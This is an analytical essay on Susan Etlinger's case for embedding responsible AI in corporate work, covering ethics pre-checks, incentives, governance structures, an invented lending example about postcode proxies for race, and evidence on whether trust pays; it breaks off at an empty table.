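# Susan Etlinger on putting responsible AI into practice inside organizations

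## Who Susan Etlinger is and what she argues

Susan Etlinger is a Californian technology analyst who writes and advises on the ethics of data and artificial intelligence (AI). She focuses on responsible AI, which means developing, selling and using AI in ways that limit harm to people and keep someone accountable. Since the mid-2010s she has repeatedly argued to business audiences that a company's ethical commitments have little effect until they shape ordinary work, such as what a team checks before it releases a feature and who has the authority to stop the release. She reached her widest audience with a 2014 TED talk, "What Do We Do With All This Big Data?", which has drawn more than 1.5 million views, according to AI Magazine's *Top 10* (2026).

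Before working on responsible AI, Etlinger earned a degree in rhetoric at the University of California, Berkeley, and worked as a technical writer and then in communications. The Org's directory profile, *Susan Etlinger*, lists leadership roles at the agencies Horn Group and Edelman. At Altimeter, a research and consulting firm owned by the consultancy Prophet, she first studied what companies could learn from social media posts.

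Etlinger turned to ethics around 2013 or 2014, she recalled in early 2021 on *Episode 21* of The ConversAItion, a podcast about AI in business and society. At the South by Southwest festival, she heard danah boyd, a founder of the research institute Data & Society, talk about a mother and daughter who had changed their names and moved away after domestic violence. When the girl turned 13, her mother let her open a Facebook account with every setting locked down. Facebook then made all profiles public without announcing it, and the girl's profile was open to anyone for two or three weeks without the family knowing. The family came to no harm. Etlinger left the talk wondering "who decides all this stuff?", and in much of her later work she tries to get companies to answer that question.

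Etlinger was at Altimeter by 2015 and still there in early 2021. By 2019 she was also a senior fellow of the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, and AI Magazine still listed that affiliation in June 2026. Microsoft's biography, online by July 2024, lists her as Director AI and Innovation, with duties covering research on the future of AI and business strategy for the company's innovation work. It gives no start date, so she moved to Microsoft sometime between early 2021 and mid-2024. By June 2026 she was working independently, and Technology Magazine's *Top 10* (2026) refers to her Microsoft job in the past tense.

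Etlinger's time at Microsoft matters a little for how one reads her. In 2021 she told The ConversAItion that, because she worked for none of the big technology companies, she did not "have skin in the game in quite the same way" as their employees. She then joined Microsoft, where, according to Technology Magazine, she led research and marketing programmes to position the company as a leader in data, AI and cloud technologies. But the texts that set out her argument all date from before that job.

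### From customer data to AI

Etlinger's argument began with customer data. In *The Trust Imperative* (2015), written at Altimeter, she and Jessica Groopman argue that the way a company uses data affects whether customers trust it, and that this trust affects the company's performance as well as its reputation. They propose a framework of questions for a company to ask at each stage of collecting and analysing data. In its summary, Altimeter dismisses "opaque, pro forma terms of service" as insufficient and predicts that AI will make the issue more urgent and more complex.

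Altimeter's next reports took up that prediction. *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2017) mostly gives advice on where AI is worth using and what data it needs, but the last of its four findings is that governance, privacy, ethics and trust are critical to the customer's experience. *The Customer Experience of AI* offers five operating principles: utility, empathy and respect, trust, fairness and safety, and accountability. Altimeter's summaries of the two reports name no author, so it is safer to attribute their views to the firm than to Etlinger.

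In a 2018 interview for Adobe's *Creating our Digital World with Artificial Intelligence*, Etlinger said that AI "absorbs and reflects and amplifies" the assumptions and bias already in society. That December she discussed her new report, *The AI Maturity Playbook*, on Practical AI, a podcast for people who build or manage AI systems. The report treated ethics and governance as one of five areas, alongside strategy, data science, product development and company culture. It also described four trends in how companies interact, decide, innovate and lead. Her slides for a 2019 talk to actuaries, *Innovation + Trust*, added a fifth trend, a shift in how companies behave from the "wild west" to responsible AI.

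When Etlinger turned from data to AI, she continued to link trust to business performance and to give executives a list of questions, but the harm she had in mind changed. With customer data, she worried that a company would know or reveal more about people than they expected. AI, as she defined it for the actuaries, can act autonomously and can learn, sometimes without human intervention. A company that uses it may therefore treat people badly based on a pattern that none of its staff chose.

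### The 2019 guide

Etlinger's *Ethical AI: A Quick-Start Guide for Executives*, published in March 2019 and sponsored by the software company Salesforce, sets out five ethical issues for business. Its definitions are a bit uneven. For instance, it defines "bias" as the processes and techniques for revealing and addressing bias in data and algorithms, which describes the remedy rather than the problem.

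On Practical AI, she illustrated the problem with Google Translate. Turkish has a single pronoun, "o", for "he" and "she". If a user translated "She is a doctor" into Turkish and back into English, the result was "He is a doctor", because the language data contained more male doctors than female ones. Google Translate did not indicate that "doctor" was nearly certain while "he" was little better than a guess. Etlinger objected to that missing warning as much as to the data.

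Explanation is the ability to tell customers, patients or citizens why an algorithm reached a decision about them. Etlinger imagined a lender that refuses a mortgage to one of the podcast's hosts and three months later grants one to the other, whose finances are much the same. The lender must be able to find out why the two decisions differed. Authenticity and disclosure applies to chatbots, voice agents and robots, most obviously when a caller does not realize that the voice on the line is synthetic.

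Governance means the policies and processes that control how AI is used inside and outside the company. Outside use matters because companies buy data and systems from one another. One control she mentioned on Practical AI was IBM's proposed Supplier's Declaration of Conformity, which would help a bank or hospital check that its vendors had examined their systems as carefully as it examined its own. The fifth issue, impact, is the effect of the ethics programme itself on people and the business. To assess this, a company might first ask whether anyone acts on the programme's recommendations.

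Etlinger sorts the questions a company should ask under three headings: ethical principles, ethical practices and ethical use. Under principles, she asks what values the company upholds and whether it has communicated them. Under practices, she asks, among other things, whether a product creates or worsens unequal outcomes by religion, gender or another sensitive category. Under use, she asks whether there are applications of AI the company will not allow.

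For example, a mortgage lender might adopt the principle of treating applicants equally whatever their race. Its practices would include searching for variables that stand in for race. On Practical AI, Etlinger singled out the ZIP code, saying that there is "no better predictor of your race". A company can leave race out of a model but keep the ZIP code, then disingenuously claim that race played no part. The lender would separately decide whether to use the model to reject applicants or only to sort files for a loan officer. It could sincerely adopt the principle and still fail in both its practices and its use of the model.

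### The argument, reconstructed

Etlinger makes her case in briefings, talks and interviews rather than in a formal argument. The numbered version below is reconstructed from what she wrote and said between 2015 and 2021, before chatbots built on large language models became widely used.

1. AI causes harm in ordinary business uses.
2. Principles alone do not change a company's conduct.
3. The decisions that cause or prevent the harm are spread across many departments.
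4. Trust gives companies a business reason to act.
5. Law arrives late.
6. Therefore companies must build ethics into their own work now.

Etlinger supports the first premise mostly with examples. When a host of Practical AI asked whether talk of the Terminator distracts from present dangers, she wanted attention on the "pragmatic, practical issues", though she did not call the larger fears trivial. In one example, a marketer whose software assumes that doctors are men will alienate female doctors. Her evidence for the third premise is the long list of people she wants involved, from researchers and engineers to lawyers, designers and human resources staff.

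The fourth premise, about trust, is supposed to explain why a company would bother with responsible AI, and the fifth, about the slowness of law, why it should not wait for instructions. Etlinger put the fifth most bluntly on a slide for the actuaries, where she wrote that regulation "will never be able to keep up with technology". If the premise about trust were false, her conclusion might still be ethically right, but an executive defending a budget would have much less reason to care.

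Etlinger argues for the second premise least directly. Under the slide heading "Good Intentions Aren't Enough," she put a remark by Solon Barocas of Cornell University that even well-intentioned developers could easily reproduce bias without proper guidance, but this concerns individual developers. On Practical AI she wanted the field to "get past virtue signaling" and into real methodologies, but she had just described the virtue signaling of people who lecture data scientists about ethics, a group in which she partly included herself. A published principle is a good intention that a company has written down, so extending her points to corporate principles takes only a short inference.

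### Do principles change conduct?

Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute makes the fuller case for the premise in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019). He counted at least 84 initiatives that had published ethical principles for AI, and noted that they were converging on something close to the four classic principles of medical ethics. That resemblance lends the principles credibility. He asked what makes such principles work in medicine, and whether AI development has it too.

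He answers that AI development lacks four things that medicine has. The first is a shared aim, supported by a legal duty. Doctors and patients both seek the patient's health, and doctors owe patients a fiduciary duty to put their interests first. A company that develops AI owes its principal duty to shareholders, and no one in the process has a position equivalent to the patient's. The second is a long professional history. The American Medical Association wrote its first code in 1847, and scandals forced later revisions of the profession's standards, while AI developers come from many disciplines and may never see the people their systems affect. The third is a set of proven methods for turning principles into rules, including ethics committees and accumulated precedents, so that practicing doctors seldom reason from the high-level principles. The fourth is legal and professional bodies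 that can punish those who break the rules.

Mittelstadt adds that people reasonably disagree about what words such as "fairness" require, and that a statement of principle hides the disagreement until someone has to build something. Etlinger gave a good example, though she was not addressing this argument. Amazon's face recognition software had wrongly matched John Lewis, the congressman and civil rights leader, with a database of criminals, and such software makes more mistakes with people of colour. One remedy is to collect more images of their faces, but Etlinger told Practical AI that some of them would rather the error rate stayed high because they do not want to be in such systems at all. Each side could appeal to fairness. A company that has adopted fairness as a principle still has to choose between them, and by Mittelstadt's reasoning, wide agreement on the principle does nothing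 to justify the choice.

*From What to How* (2019), a review of tools for putting AI ethics into practice, also describes a large gap between principles and practice, and attributes it partly to differing interpretations of each principle.

Mittelstadt compared two fields and reviewed what the initiatives had published. He did not follow companies before and after they adopted principles, so his paper cannot show whether or how much their conduct changed. His title also makes a weaker claim than the premise, since principles that cannot guarantee ethical AI may still do some good.

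*Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020), which proposes that companies audit their own systems, concedes that critics find AI principles vague and weak on accountability, but makes a decent case for using them anyway, as a "North Star". Auditors would take the principles a company has declared, consider how a product might fail to meet them, and check for those failures before release. The same reasoning applies to staff who are not auditors. An engineer who objects that a feature feels wrong can cite only her conscience. If she can object that it breaks a published commitment, she is harder to dismiss, because her manager has to explain why the commitment does not apply.

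It is less clear that the engineer will win the argument. Mittelstadt finds some cause for hope in the protests by Google's own employees, but he also observes that people who put the public's interest before the company's often suffer serious personal consequences. A principle strengthens the engineer's argument but doesn't protect her job. Mittelstadt accepts that principles have strongly influenced doctors, but in medicine licensing boards and review committees backed those principles.

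The premise is therefore too strong. Principles can affect conduct when someone is responsible for applying them and ignoring them has consequences; otherwise, the outcome depends on individual conviction. This weaker premise is enough to support Etlinger's conclusion. She has not told companies to do without principles, and her guide lists clarifying them as one possible starting point. By 2021 she was making the same comparison as Mittelstadt, telling The ConversAItion that technology lacks the ethical norms of medicine and law.

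His reasons, however, challenge her position more than his verdict does. A company can develop methods on its own, and perhaps in time something like professional norms, which are two of the four things he finds missing. But it can hardly impose on itself a duty to put users before shareholders, or set up an independent body with the power to punish it, so a company that followed Etlinger's guide fully would still lack both.

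## How a company builds ethics into its work

Most of Etlinger's practical advice is about methods a company can develop on its own. In the 2019 guide, Etlinger tells companies to decide first what they will do, what they won't do and in what order. A natural first issue is whether the company has enough data and whether that data is clean and labelled. A company that has already dealt with this might look for bias in a data set or model, or start with a single group of staff, such as its researchers.

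She gives no rule for choosing between these. A company that began with its data could spend a year on labelling while a biased model stayed in use. One of her scoping questions, whether a product affects some groups disproportionately, would be a good way to rank the issues. But she also suggests looking for "quick wins", and the easiest problem to fix may not be the one that hurts the most people.

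She also wants companies to listen before they act, including to people outside the company. Paula Goldman, then Salesforce's chief ethical use officer, told her that companies could not solve these problems "as islands". The guide refers readers to groups such as the Partnership on AI, which already share what they have learned. Etlinger asks executives to consider whose interests and experiences they have "assumed rather than consulted".

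### A team sport

Etlinger calls AI a "team sport" and suggests tasks or considerations for eleven groups, from data scientists to shareholders. Data scientists look for stand-ins for race and other protected characteristics. Product teams find places to warn users that a result is uncertain. Lawyers study privacy law and write acceptable-use policies for situations without legal precedent. Human resources staff revise onboarding, performance reviews and incentives, and communications staff explain how the company does and doesn't use AI. Outside the company, academic ethicists preview key decisions.

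Companies involve so many people because no department sees the whole problem. A data scientist may find a suspicious correlation, while only a salesperson knows what the customer plans to do with the model. Kathy Baxter, an ethical AI architect at Salesforce, told Etlinger that the people closest to customers are the most likely to find issues early, provided they feel safe reporting them. Lily Jampol, a social scientist at a diversity consultancy, added that people from more varied backgrounds spot problems that others would miss.

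Etlinger rejects an "ethics police" because she worries that staff will treat ethics as a compliance exercise. She wants companies to build relationships "from the ground up" instead. She doesn't spell out the objection, but a likely reason is that a team expecting an inspection will prepare for it and may keep its doubts to itself.

A company with no one policing its ethics needs another way to hold back a harmful product, and the guide gives little detail on how to do this.

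### The ethics pre-check

Etlinger's most specific advice is about product development. She recommends an "ethics pre-check", in which a team discusses whether a proposed product, service or feature could have biased or unintended results. She fits it into agile development, in which teams build software in short cycles and revise it as they learn. Agile teams often keep a "definition of ready", which lists what they must settle before starting a piece of work, and a "definition of done", which lists what must be true before they release it. Etlinger includes the pre-check in both. After the work, the team holds a retrospective to discuss what went well and what to do differently next time.

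Every feature already passes through these points, so nobody has to remember to call in an ethicist, which helps because ethicists are scarce. For Salesforce's *Building Ethics into AI* (2019), staff at Salesforce and Workday surveyed 110 people who worked on or studied responsible technology, then brought 23 of them together for a workshop. Most were the only people in their organizations whose sole job was ethics. They too had found it useful to add ethical questions to existing processes before inventing new ones. This is weak independent support because Salesforce sponsored Etlinger's guide and drew its respondents from the organizers' own networks and the Partnership on AI.

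A pre-check is also only a discussion. A feature with a known, unsolved problem can meet a definition of done that just requires the team to have held that discussion, but it would fail one that requires a particular result, such as an error rate below a set limit. Etlinger does not specify which kind she means, and the choice largely determines whether the pre-check can stop such a feature.

### Incentives and the 2019 talk

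Raising a problem can cost an employee money. A product manager whose bonus depends on user engagement loses money by removing a feature that keeps people hooked, and a salesperson who turns away a customer loses the commission. Etlinger therefore asks companies to reward ethical behaviour even when it conflicts with their usual metrics. She wants business software companies to give sales staff "incentives and protections" for reporting that a potential customer may use a product harmfully. She doesn't describe the protections, but a company might pay the commission on a sale it declines for ethical reasons, or let staff report concerns to someone above their manager.

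In her 2019 talk to the Casualty Actuarial Society, a professional body for insurance actuaries, Etlinger arranged these ideas into a four-part programme:

- **Research and data science:** ethical data use, checklists, methodologies and model audits.
- **Product and solution development:** ethics built into the agile process, privacy by design, design for empathy and ethics audits.
- **Governance:** scenario planning, explainability, feedback loops, ethics education, advisory councils, further audits, and ethical principles tied to OKRs.
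- **Culture and community:** diverse and empowered employees, incentives for ethical conduct, performance indicators based on values, and a community of practice.

A team using OKRs, or objectives and key results, sets an objective and a few measurable results that show whether it has met it. A lender with a principle of fairness might set the objective of treating similar applicants alike, with the key result of cutting the gap in approval rates between racial groups to below four percentage points by the end of the year. Managers would then review the team on fairness as well as sales.

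This goes further than the guide because missing a target has consequences, but it works only if the target is good. A team could fully meet a measurable target, such as holding a pre-check for every feature, while the gap grew.

### An invented example: the lender's postcodes

Suppose a lender builds a model to score its personal loan applications and plans to license it to smaller lenders. The lender, its staff and all the figures here are invented. The model does not use race, but it uses postcodes, which correlate with race in the cities where the lender operates.

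A data scientist looks for such correlations, as Etlinger recommends, and trains the model with and without postcodes. The model that uses postcodes approves Black applicants nine percentage points less often than white applicants with similar incomes and debts. Removing postcodes narrows the gap to three points, but the lender can expect to lose another $2 million a year to defaults. The data scientist reports these results but has no power to withhold the model.

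The product manager, engineers and designers discuss her results at the pre-check. They could refuse to call the work ready until someone decides what to do about postcodes. But the product manager has a launch date to meet, and the definition of ready requires only that the team hold a pre-check, so the team notes the concern and starts building.

The lawyer then considers whether the lender could defend the gap under anti-discrimination law. That question is more pressing here than privacy law or acceptable-use policies, which are on Etlinger's list for the legal department. If the lawyer decides that the lender could not defend the gap, the release will probably stop. If he decides that the lender has a reasonable case and some risk of being sued, his opinion is advice, and the product manager can accept the risk. The lawyer also writes a policy that forbids other lenders to reject applicants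 on the score alone.

Before release, the team repeats the pre-check, as its definition of done requires. The team has set no limit on the gap, so it releases the model. A limit of four points would have blocked the release until somebody either fixed the model or openly changed the limit.

A salesperson then learns that a prospective client plans to reject low scorers automatically, regardless of the policy. She reports this, and because the lender has followed the guide, she does not lose pay for doing so. But her director, who has a quarterly target, can still sign the contract.

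At the retrospective, the team agrees that it should have dealt with postcodes sooner and adds a test for them to its definition of ready. This will improve the next model but won't help the applicants this one has already rejected.

Everyone in this story did roughly what Etlinger asks, and the harm still happened. The staff participated, in that each had a task or a say, but the lender lacked accountability, which requires a named person or body to explain a decision and bear its consequences. The product manager chose between $2 million and six percentage points by default when he kept to his schedule, and nobody asked him to justify it.

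In her guide, Etlinger has companies ask how they will manage trade-offs and "Who will make those decisions?" But she doesn't assign the decisions to anyone, and her eleven groups include neither executives nor the board. She was writing for executives, so perhaps she assumed that they would decide. An executive could also read the guide, hand out the eleven sets of tasks and reasonably believe that those tasks covered the trade-offs.

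The lender could close the gap by giving its chief risk officer the final decision, requiring her to write down her reasons, and counting the results in her performance review. She would still depend on the data scientist and the salesperson to find the problems. A few inspectors will miss what staff across the company can see, so Etlinger's argument against an ethics police is a good one for finding problems, but it is much weaker as an argument against giving someone the authority to settle the problems staff have found.

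### Where the authority could sit

Microsoft's *Building a Foundation for AI Success* (2023), a white paper for business leaders, suggests that companies consider a centralized, distributed or hub-and-spoke model for governing AI. It names no author, so it is best treated as a company publication, although a stray link in its notes to a folder belonging to a user called "setlinger" suggests that Etlinger worked on it. She is the named author of at least the second post, on business strategy, in the accompanying blog series, Microsoft's *Building a foundation for AI success* (2023).

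Microsoft lists the three arrangements without defining or comparing them, but the lender example shows how they might differ. In a centralized arrangement, one committee would rule on every model in the company. It would apply the same standard to each and be under less pressure from the product manager's deadline, but it would be slower and would know only what teams told it. In a distributed arrangement, each product group would rule on its own models. Decisions would be quick and well informed, but the product manager might be judging his own launch.

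A hub-and-spoke arrangement would place a trained person in each group to handle ordinary cases and send difficult ones, such as the postcodes, to a central body. This suits Etlinger's method best because it keeps many people involved and gives them somewhere to take disputes. It would have helped the lender only if the central body had the power to stop a release. Any of the three arrangements can be purely advisory, so a company still has to decide who holds that power.

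The blog series doesn't settle this either. In the fifth post, on organization and culture, Microsoft recommends a clear operating model, such as a centre of excellence or a distributed team, so that staff can share good practice and leaders can see which AI projects are under way. This is mainly advice on spreading AI through a company. In the sixth post, Microsoft includes "accountability structures" in its definition of AI governance, then mostly refers readers to its other publications.

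### What responsible-AI staff report

Interviews with people who do this work suggest that the invented lender is fairly typical. For *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality* (2020), Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed 26 people, 21 of them based in the United States, at 19 organizations. The interviews took place in late 2019, only months after Etlinger published her guide, so the findings are a better test of her diagnosis than of her method. The researchers found some interviewees through others, which tends to produce a sample of people who know one another and care about the subject.

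More than half of the 26 interviewees worked on their initiatives alone, and 11 volunteered time outside their official jobs. Some volunteers had trouble fitting the work into their performance evaluations, which supports Etlinger's advice to involve human resources. Responsibilities were often unclear, and one interviewee described running into the question "Whose job is this?" When asked about having the autonomy to make important decisions, one data scientist replied, "More senior people are making the decisions." Some interviewees also lacked data on sensitive characteristics, which the lender's data scientist had needed to measure the gap.

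Staff at a few organizations that were doing better described review boards, cross-departmental roles, ways to escalate issues to management, and processes for holding teams to their commitments. They liked sharing accountability among teams, so involving many teams is not a problem in itself. The invented lender involved many teams but had no way to escalate a dispute.

Rakova and colleagues also ran a workshop at a machine learning conference, where 13 small groups redesigned an imaginary AI company. Several groups wanted people at many levels, from employees to board members, to have a veto over AI systems that nobody could overrule. The participants had chosen to attend a session on responsible AI, and they would not have to pay the company's costs. Such a veto would have stopped the postcode model, but it would also let one mistaken objector permanently stop a good product, so companies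 may hesitate to adopt it. Requiring a named decision-maker to answer objections in writing is a weaker safeguard but easier for a company to accept.

*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), a qualitative study of AI ethics workers by Ali and colleagues, is less favorable to Etlinger's approach. The workers described companies whose policies, practices and results did not match. Because they lacked formal authority, they relied on influence and personal charisma to win over product teams, often at high personal risk. Ali and colleagues call them "ethics entrepreneurs".

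These workers were already building relationships from the ground up, much as Etlinger advises. They did so because they had few other options, and it put them at risk. The risk was sometimes greatest for workers from marginalized backgrounds. This matters for her advice about diversity, because a company that counts on diverse staff to notice what others miss may be asking the people with the most to lose to speak first. The protections that Etlinger mentions only briefly are therefore very important.

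Responsible-AI work has since become more formal. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of practitioners published between 2019 and August 2025. Early studies mostly described individual advocates who improvised. Since 2023, researchers have more often found specialized jobs, established procedures for testing fairness, and steering committees or oversight boards drawn from several departments. Practitioners now adapt fairness checklists to their existing workflows, much as Etlinger proposed with the pre-check. At some companies, good documentation of how models perform counts towards staff performance indicators, similar to her idea of tying principles to OKRs.

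More than 120 of the 161 studies mention that companies often do not prioritize responsible AI over other AI development. A similar number find that even the people assigned to the work often lack the training for it. In one study, participants tried to remove bias by deleting a sensitive characteristic such as sex from the data, the same mistake as dropping race but keeping postcodes. A few studies of regulated fields, including finance, found that companies often made fairness testing a formal requirement but rarely supported it systematically or provided staff with the right expertise.

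Five of the nine authors work at Microsoft Research, and all nine have published studies of the kind they reviewed. Most of the evidence is what practitioners told interviewers. Only two of the 161 studies included controlled experiments, and the review does not compare companies that followed a method like Etlinger's with companies that didn't.

Deng and colleagues don't measure authority directly either. They report that internal policies have given practitioners more support and clearer mandates, but a mandate to test a model may not include the power to hold it back. A lender today is more likely than one in 2019 to employ someone whose job includes checking the postcodes. It is still unclear how often that person, or the board she reports to, can stop a launch.

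## Whether trust can be measured and whether it pays

Letting someone stop a launch will sometimes cost a company money. In her 2019 guide, Etlinger assures executives that AI ethics is "by no means a zero-sum game", meaning that a company can behave well without giving up growth. She also predicts that trust in AI products "will be key to growth".

Etlinger's prediction that trust drives growth is much harder to defend than her assurance that ethics and growth don't always conflict. A few companies that prospered by behaving ethically would be enough to support the assurance. To support the prediction, she needs evidence that customers notice how a company uses AI, trust it more or less as a result, and then buy more or less from it. The lender in the invented example would lose $2 million a year by dropping postcodes, and it would want to know whether trust would make up that loss.

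Etlinger and Groopman made the same argument about customer data in 2015. In its summary of their report, Altimeter says there is growing evidence for the argument and urges chief executives to examine how their data practices affect customer relationships, reputation, risk and revenue.

The link between a company's conduct and its customers' trust may be weaker for AI than for consumer data. As Altimeter observed, stories about companies' use of that data appeared nearly every week, so customers had some chance of hearing about bad practice. But someone whose loan application was rejected by a model may not know that a model was used.

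The guide offers less evidence about AI. Etlinger notes that Alphabet had warned investors that flawed AI could affect its revenues, and Microsoft had warned of "brand or reputational harm". Both warnings are about what a company could lose when its AI goes wrong, which is a good reason to spend money on ethics but doesn't show that trust produces growth. She relies on Paula Goldman of Salesforce for that claim. Goldman told her that organizations that work hard to keep people's trust "are going to win".

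Salesforce sponsored the guide, and two of the three people Etlinger quotes in it, Goldman and Kathy Baxter, worked there. Altimeter disclosed the sponsorship and said that Salesforce may have informed the research, but that all the findings and analysis were independent. Etlinger had linked trust to business performance four years earlier, so there is little reason to think she adopted the view for this sponsor. But Salesforce sells software for managing customer relationships, so it benefits if buyers believe that trust brings growth. Goldman's prediction is therefore weak evidence.

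### What Etlinger would track

Etlinger's last recommendation in the guide is to track the programme's impact. She suggests asking whether the company is adopting the programme's recommendations, whether ethics sets its product apart, and whether customers mention ethics as a reason to trust the brand. For shareholders, she wants the company to develop and keep testing a way to evaluate the effect on brand preference, risk, and customer and employee loyalty. Her scoping questions also cover the effect on people, including whether a product affects some groups disproportionately.

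Several of these are proxy measures for things the company can't observe directly. For example, it can count the customers who come back as a sign of trust. Etlinger doesn't give a formula or a target for any of these measures, and she admitted there was "as yet no generally accepted set of standard ethics metrics".

Companies have more to work with in 2026. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) describes several standards and tests:

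- ISO/IEC 42001, from 2023, is the first global management-system standard for AI. Companies can seek certification of how they manage their AI systems.
- The Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework gives companies a common format for describing their AI governance. An informal task force led by the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organization, developed the second version, released in May 2026. More than 50 organizations have pledged to report under it voluntarily.
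- MLCommons, an engineering consortium, runs a set of safety tests called AILuminate, and a benchmark that measures how far a system's safeguards weaken under attack.

The first two deal with a company's processes and the third with how its systems behave. None is a standard measure of whether people trust a system or whether an ethics programme has helped the business. Etlinger's admission therefore still holds for these two things, which her business case most depends on. Microsoft's researchers also found "significant validity gaps" in how behaviour is tested, both in common ways of scoring adversarial tests and in having one AI system grade another.

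### Four things a company can measure

To report on its ethics programme, the invented lender could count activity, such as the share of staff who have completed training. It could measure the model's performance, such as how often it wrongly predicts default for applicants of each race. It could ask applicants whether they trust it. Or it could look for harm, such as creditworthy people losing a home because it refused them a loan.

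Activity is the easiest to measure because the lender already has the training records. Comparing error rates requires data on race, which companies often lack. Measuring trust requires surveying people, including those who took their business elsewhere. Harm is the hardest to measure because the lender seldom learns whether someone it refused would have repaid.

Etlinger's proposed measures cover activity, trust, performance and harm. The adoption of recommendations measures activity, while loyalty and brand preference are proxies for trust. Effects on different groups could measure either performance or harm. She lists risk reduction under shareholders, where it most naturally means reducing risk to the company. That can miss harm to other people, since a lender loses nothing when it unfairly refuses an applicant and nobody notices.

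### Why loyalty can mislead

The lender might judge its programme by repeat business. In this invented example, it starts the programme in its northern branches in January, and staff there begin explaining refusals and reviewing complaints. By December, the share of northern customers who take their next loan from the lender has risen from 70% to 76%, and the ethics team attributes the rise to the programme.

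But in March the lender also cut its interest rates across the country. In the southern branches, which have not started the programme, the share rose from 66% to 72%. To estimate the programme's effect, the lender subtracts the southern rise from the northern one:

(76 − 70) − (72 − 66) = 0 percentage points

The southern branches show roughly what would have happened in the north without the programme. This comparison works only if the two regions would otherwise have changed by the same amount. If a rival had opened branches in the north that year, the programme might have kept customers whom the lender would otherwise have lost, and the calculation would not show this benefit.

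The lender could do better by drawing lots to decide which branches start first, so that the two groups differ only by chance. It would also need a lot of customers, because with 1,000 in each region each year, a difference of a point or two could easily be luck. It can't test the effect of publishing its principles this way, because customers in both regions can read them.

Even if the programme raised loyalty, the lender would not know whether it had raised trust. A borrower with a poor credit record may come back because nobody else will lend to her.

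### Trust without trustworthiness

A company can also win people's trust without deserving it any more than before. An applicant sees the lender's advertising, its website and one decision, but she can't see the approval gap, which shows up only across many applications. The lender could raise her trust by writing kinder refusal letters while it kept using the same model. If it instead published the nine-point gap and closed it, it would deserve more trust but might lose customers who had never heard of the problem. A manager whose bonus depended on a trust survey would have good reason to choose kinder letters over publishing and closing the gap.

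People also give or withhold trust for reasons that have little to do with conduct. Catalyst's *The architecture of trust in business* reports an Edelman Trust Institute finding that 70% of people hesitate to trust those with different values or information sources. The finding concerns trust between people and doesn't measure trust in AI. But if customers treat companies the same way, a trust score will partly reflect whether they think the company shares their values.

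A responsible company should sometimes want people to trust its product less. Microsoft lists "misplaced trust in AI outputs" among the risks of conversational AI. The warning Etlinger wanted from Google Translate would rightly have made users rely less on some of its words.

The business case for responsible AI has a serious problem, because customers reward companies they trust, even if those companies lack the trustworthiness that ethics requires. The business case holds only where customers, or someone they listen to, can tell whether a company deserves their trust. Etlinger asks for disclosure and explanation, which would help. Without them, a company might earn as much from ethics washing, which improves its image without changing its conduct, as from behaving ethically.

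### What companies say about the benefits

The most detailed survey evidence comes from *Responsible AI Management*, by Hirsch, Ott and Westover-Munoz, who worked at Ohio State University. Between February and July 2023, early in the spread of generative AI, they surveyed people who work on data governance at US companies. The technology company Cisco funded the research through an unrestricted gift. An association of privacy professionals emailed the survey to 35,000 people, and other groups also circulated it, but only 75 people gave usable responses. About 80% of them worked at companies with at least 1,000 employees, and 45% worked in information technology.

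Every respondent said their company got at least some value from managing AI responsibly, and nearly 40% said "a lot" or "a great deal". Companies with more mature programmes tended to report more value, with a correlation of 0.50 (0 means no association and 1 a perfect one).

That is a fairly strong correlation, but it doesn't show that the programmes created the value. The same person rated both the programme and its benefits, so an enthusiast could have scored both highly. Successful companies may also have more to spend on ethics. Even respondents who described their company's programme as nonexistent or not yet implemented reported some value, which suggests the ratings partly reflect general goodwill. Only 25% of the companies measured their own performance on responsible AI, so most of the ratings were probably impressions.

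Hirsch and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They call the ratings subjective, note that they did not compare the value with the cost, and warn that companies with the most developed programmes may have been more likely to respond.

Among the benefits of responsible AI, respondents gave product quality the highest average rating, ahead of competitive advantage and a reputation for trustworthiness, although the differences were small. Perhaps responsible AI pays mainly by making products more accurate and closer to what customers expect. That would support Etlinger's conclusion that ethics and growth can go together, though trust would be a smaller part of the explanation. The effect on products would also be easier to check, because a company can test a product's accuracy more directly than its customers' trust.

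A later survey, which Microsoft commissioned from the market research firm IDC, has the same weaknesses. More than 75% of organizations that used responsible-AI tools to manage risk reported benefits in areas such as privacy, customer experience, brand reputation and consumer trust, according to Mexico Business News' *Microsoft Is Betting on Governance to Shape the Future of AI*. Microsoft's *Our 2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) cites the survey after stating that trustworthy AI is "good for business".

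Microsoft's *Explore the business case for responsible AI in new IDC whitepaper* also highlights that more than 30% of respondents named a lack of governance and risk management solutions as the top barrier to adopting AI. Microsoft sells such solutions. Organizations that have already chosen a tool are also likely to think well of it, and the 75% figure doesn't show how similar organizations fared without one.

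### The one percent

Very few companies may have put responsible AI into practice fully enough to test Etlinger's claim. The World Economic Forum's *Advancing Responsible AI Innovation* (2025), a playbook produced with the consultancy Accenture, reports that less than 1% of organizations have fully operationalized responsible AI. The figure comes from a 2025 survey of 1,500 companies by Accenture and Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI. The academic paper on that research had not yet been published when the playbook came out in September 2025.

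The researchers sorted companies into four stages, leaving out those with no AI adoption or strategy. In 2025, 14% were at the first stage, where efforts are ad hoc, 67% were at the second, where a company has a strategy but has barely put it into practice, and 19% were at the third, where a company has systematically introduced a variety of measures. Fewer than 15 companies reached the fourth stage, which requires a company to anticipate risks across its whole value chain and actively involve outsiders. A company could do much of what Etlinger recommends without meeting that standard.

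The playbook compares these results with a 2024 survey of 1,000 companies. The share at the third stage rose from 14% to 19%, but the share at the first stage also rose, from 8% to 14%. The samples differ in size, so some of the change may come from who took part. The World Economic Forum cites an Accenture report for the 2024 figures. *Responsible AI in the Global Context* (Reuel, Connolly and colleagues, 2024) probably describes the same survey. It also covers 1,000 organizations, and scores them on both company-wide measures and measures for particular AI systems.

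Accenture advises companies on AI, so it gains if they believe they have a long way to go. Still, practitioners in other studies also describe a wide gap between policy and practice, and the figure is believable given how the researchers defined the fourth stage. The figure doesn't show whether responsible AI pays, and fewer than 15 companies would be too few to compare profits usefully. The World Economic Forum nevertheless tells leaders that responsible AI can strongly improve product quality and contract win rates, citing a report by Accenture and Amazon Web Services, which sells cloud computing.

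### Microsoft's figures

Microsoft, Etlinger's former employer, publishes more about its responsible AI programme than most companies could. Its 2026 report contains dozens of numbers, and sorting the main ones shows what a large company can easily count.

| Kind of measure | Main figures from Microsoft |
|---|---|
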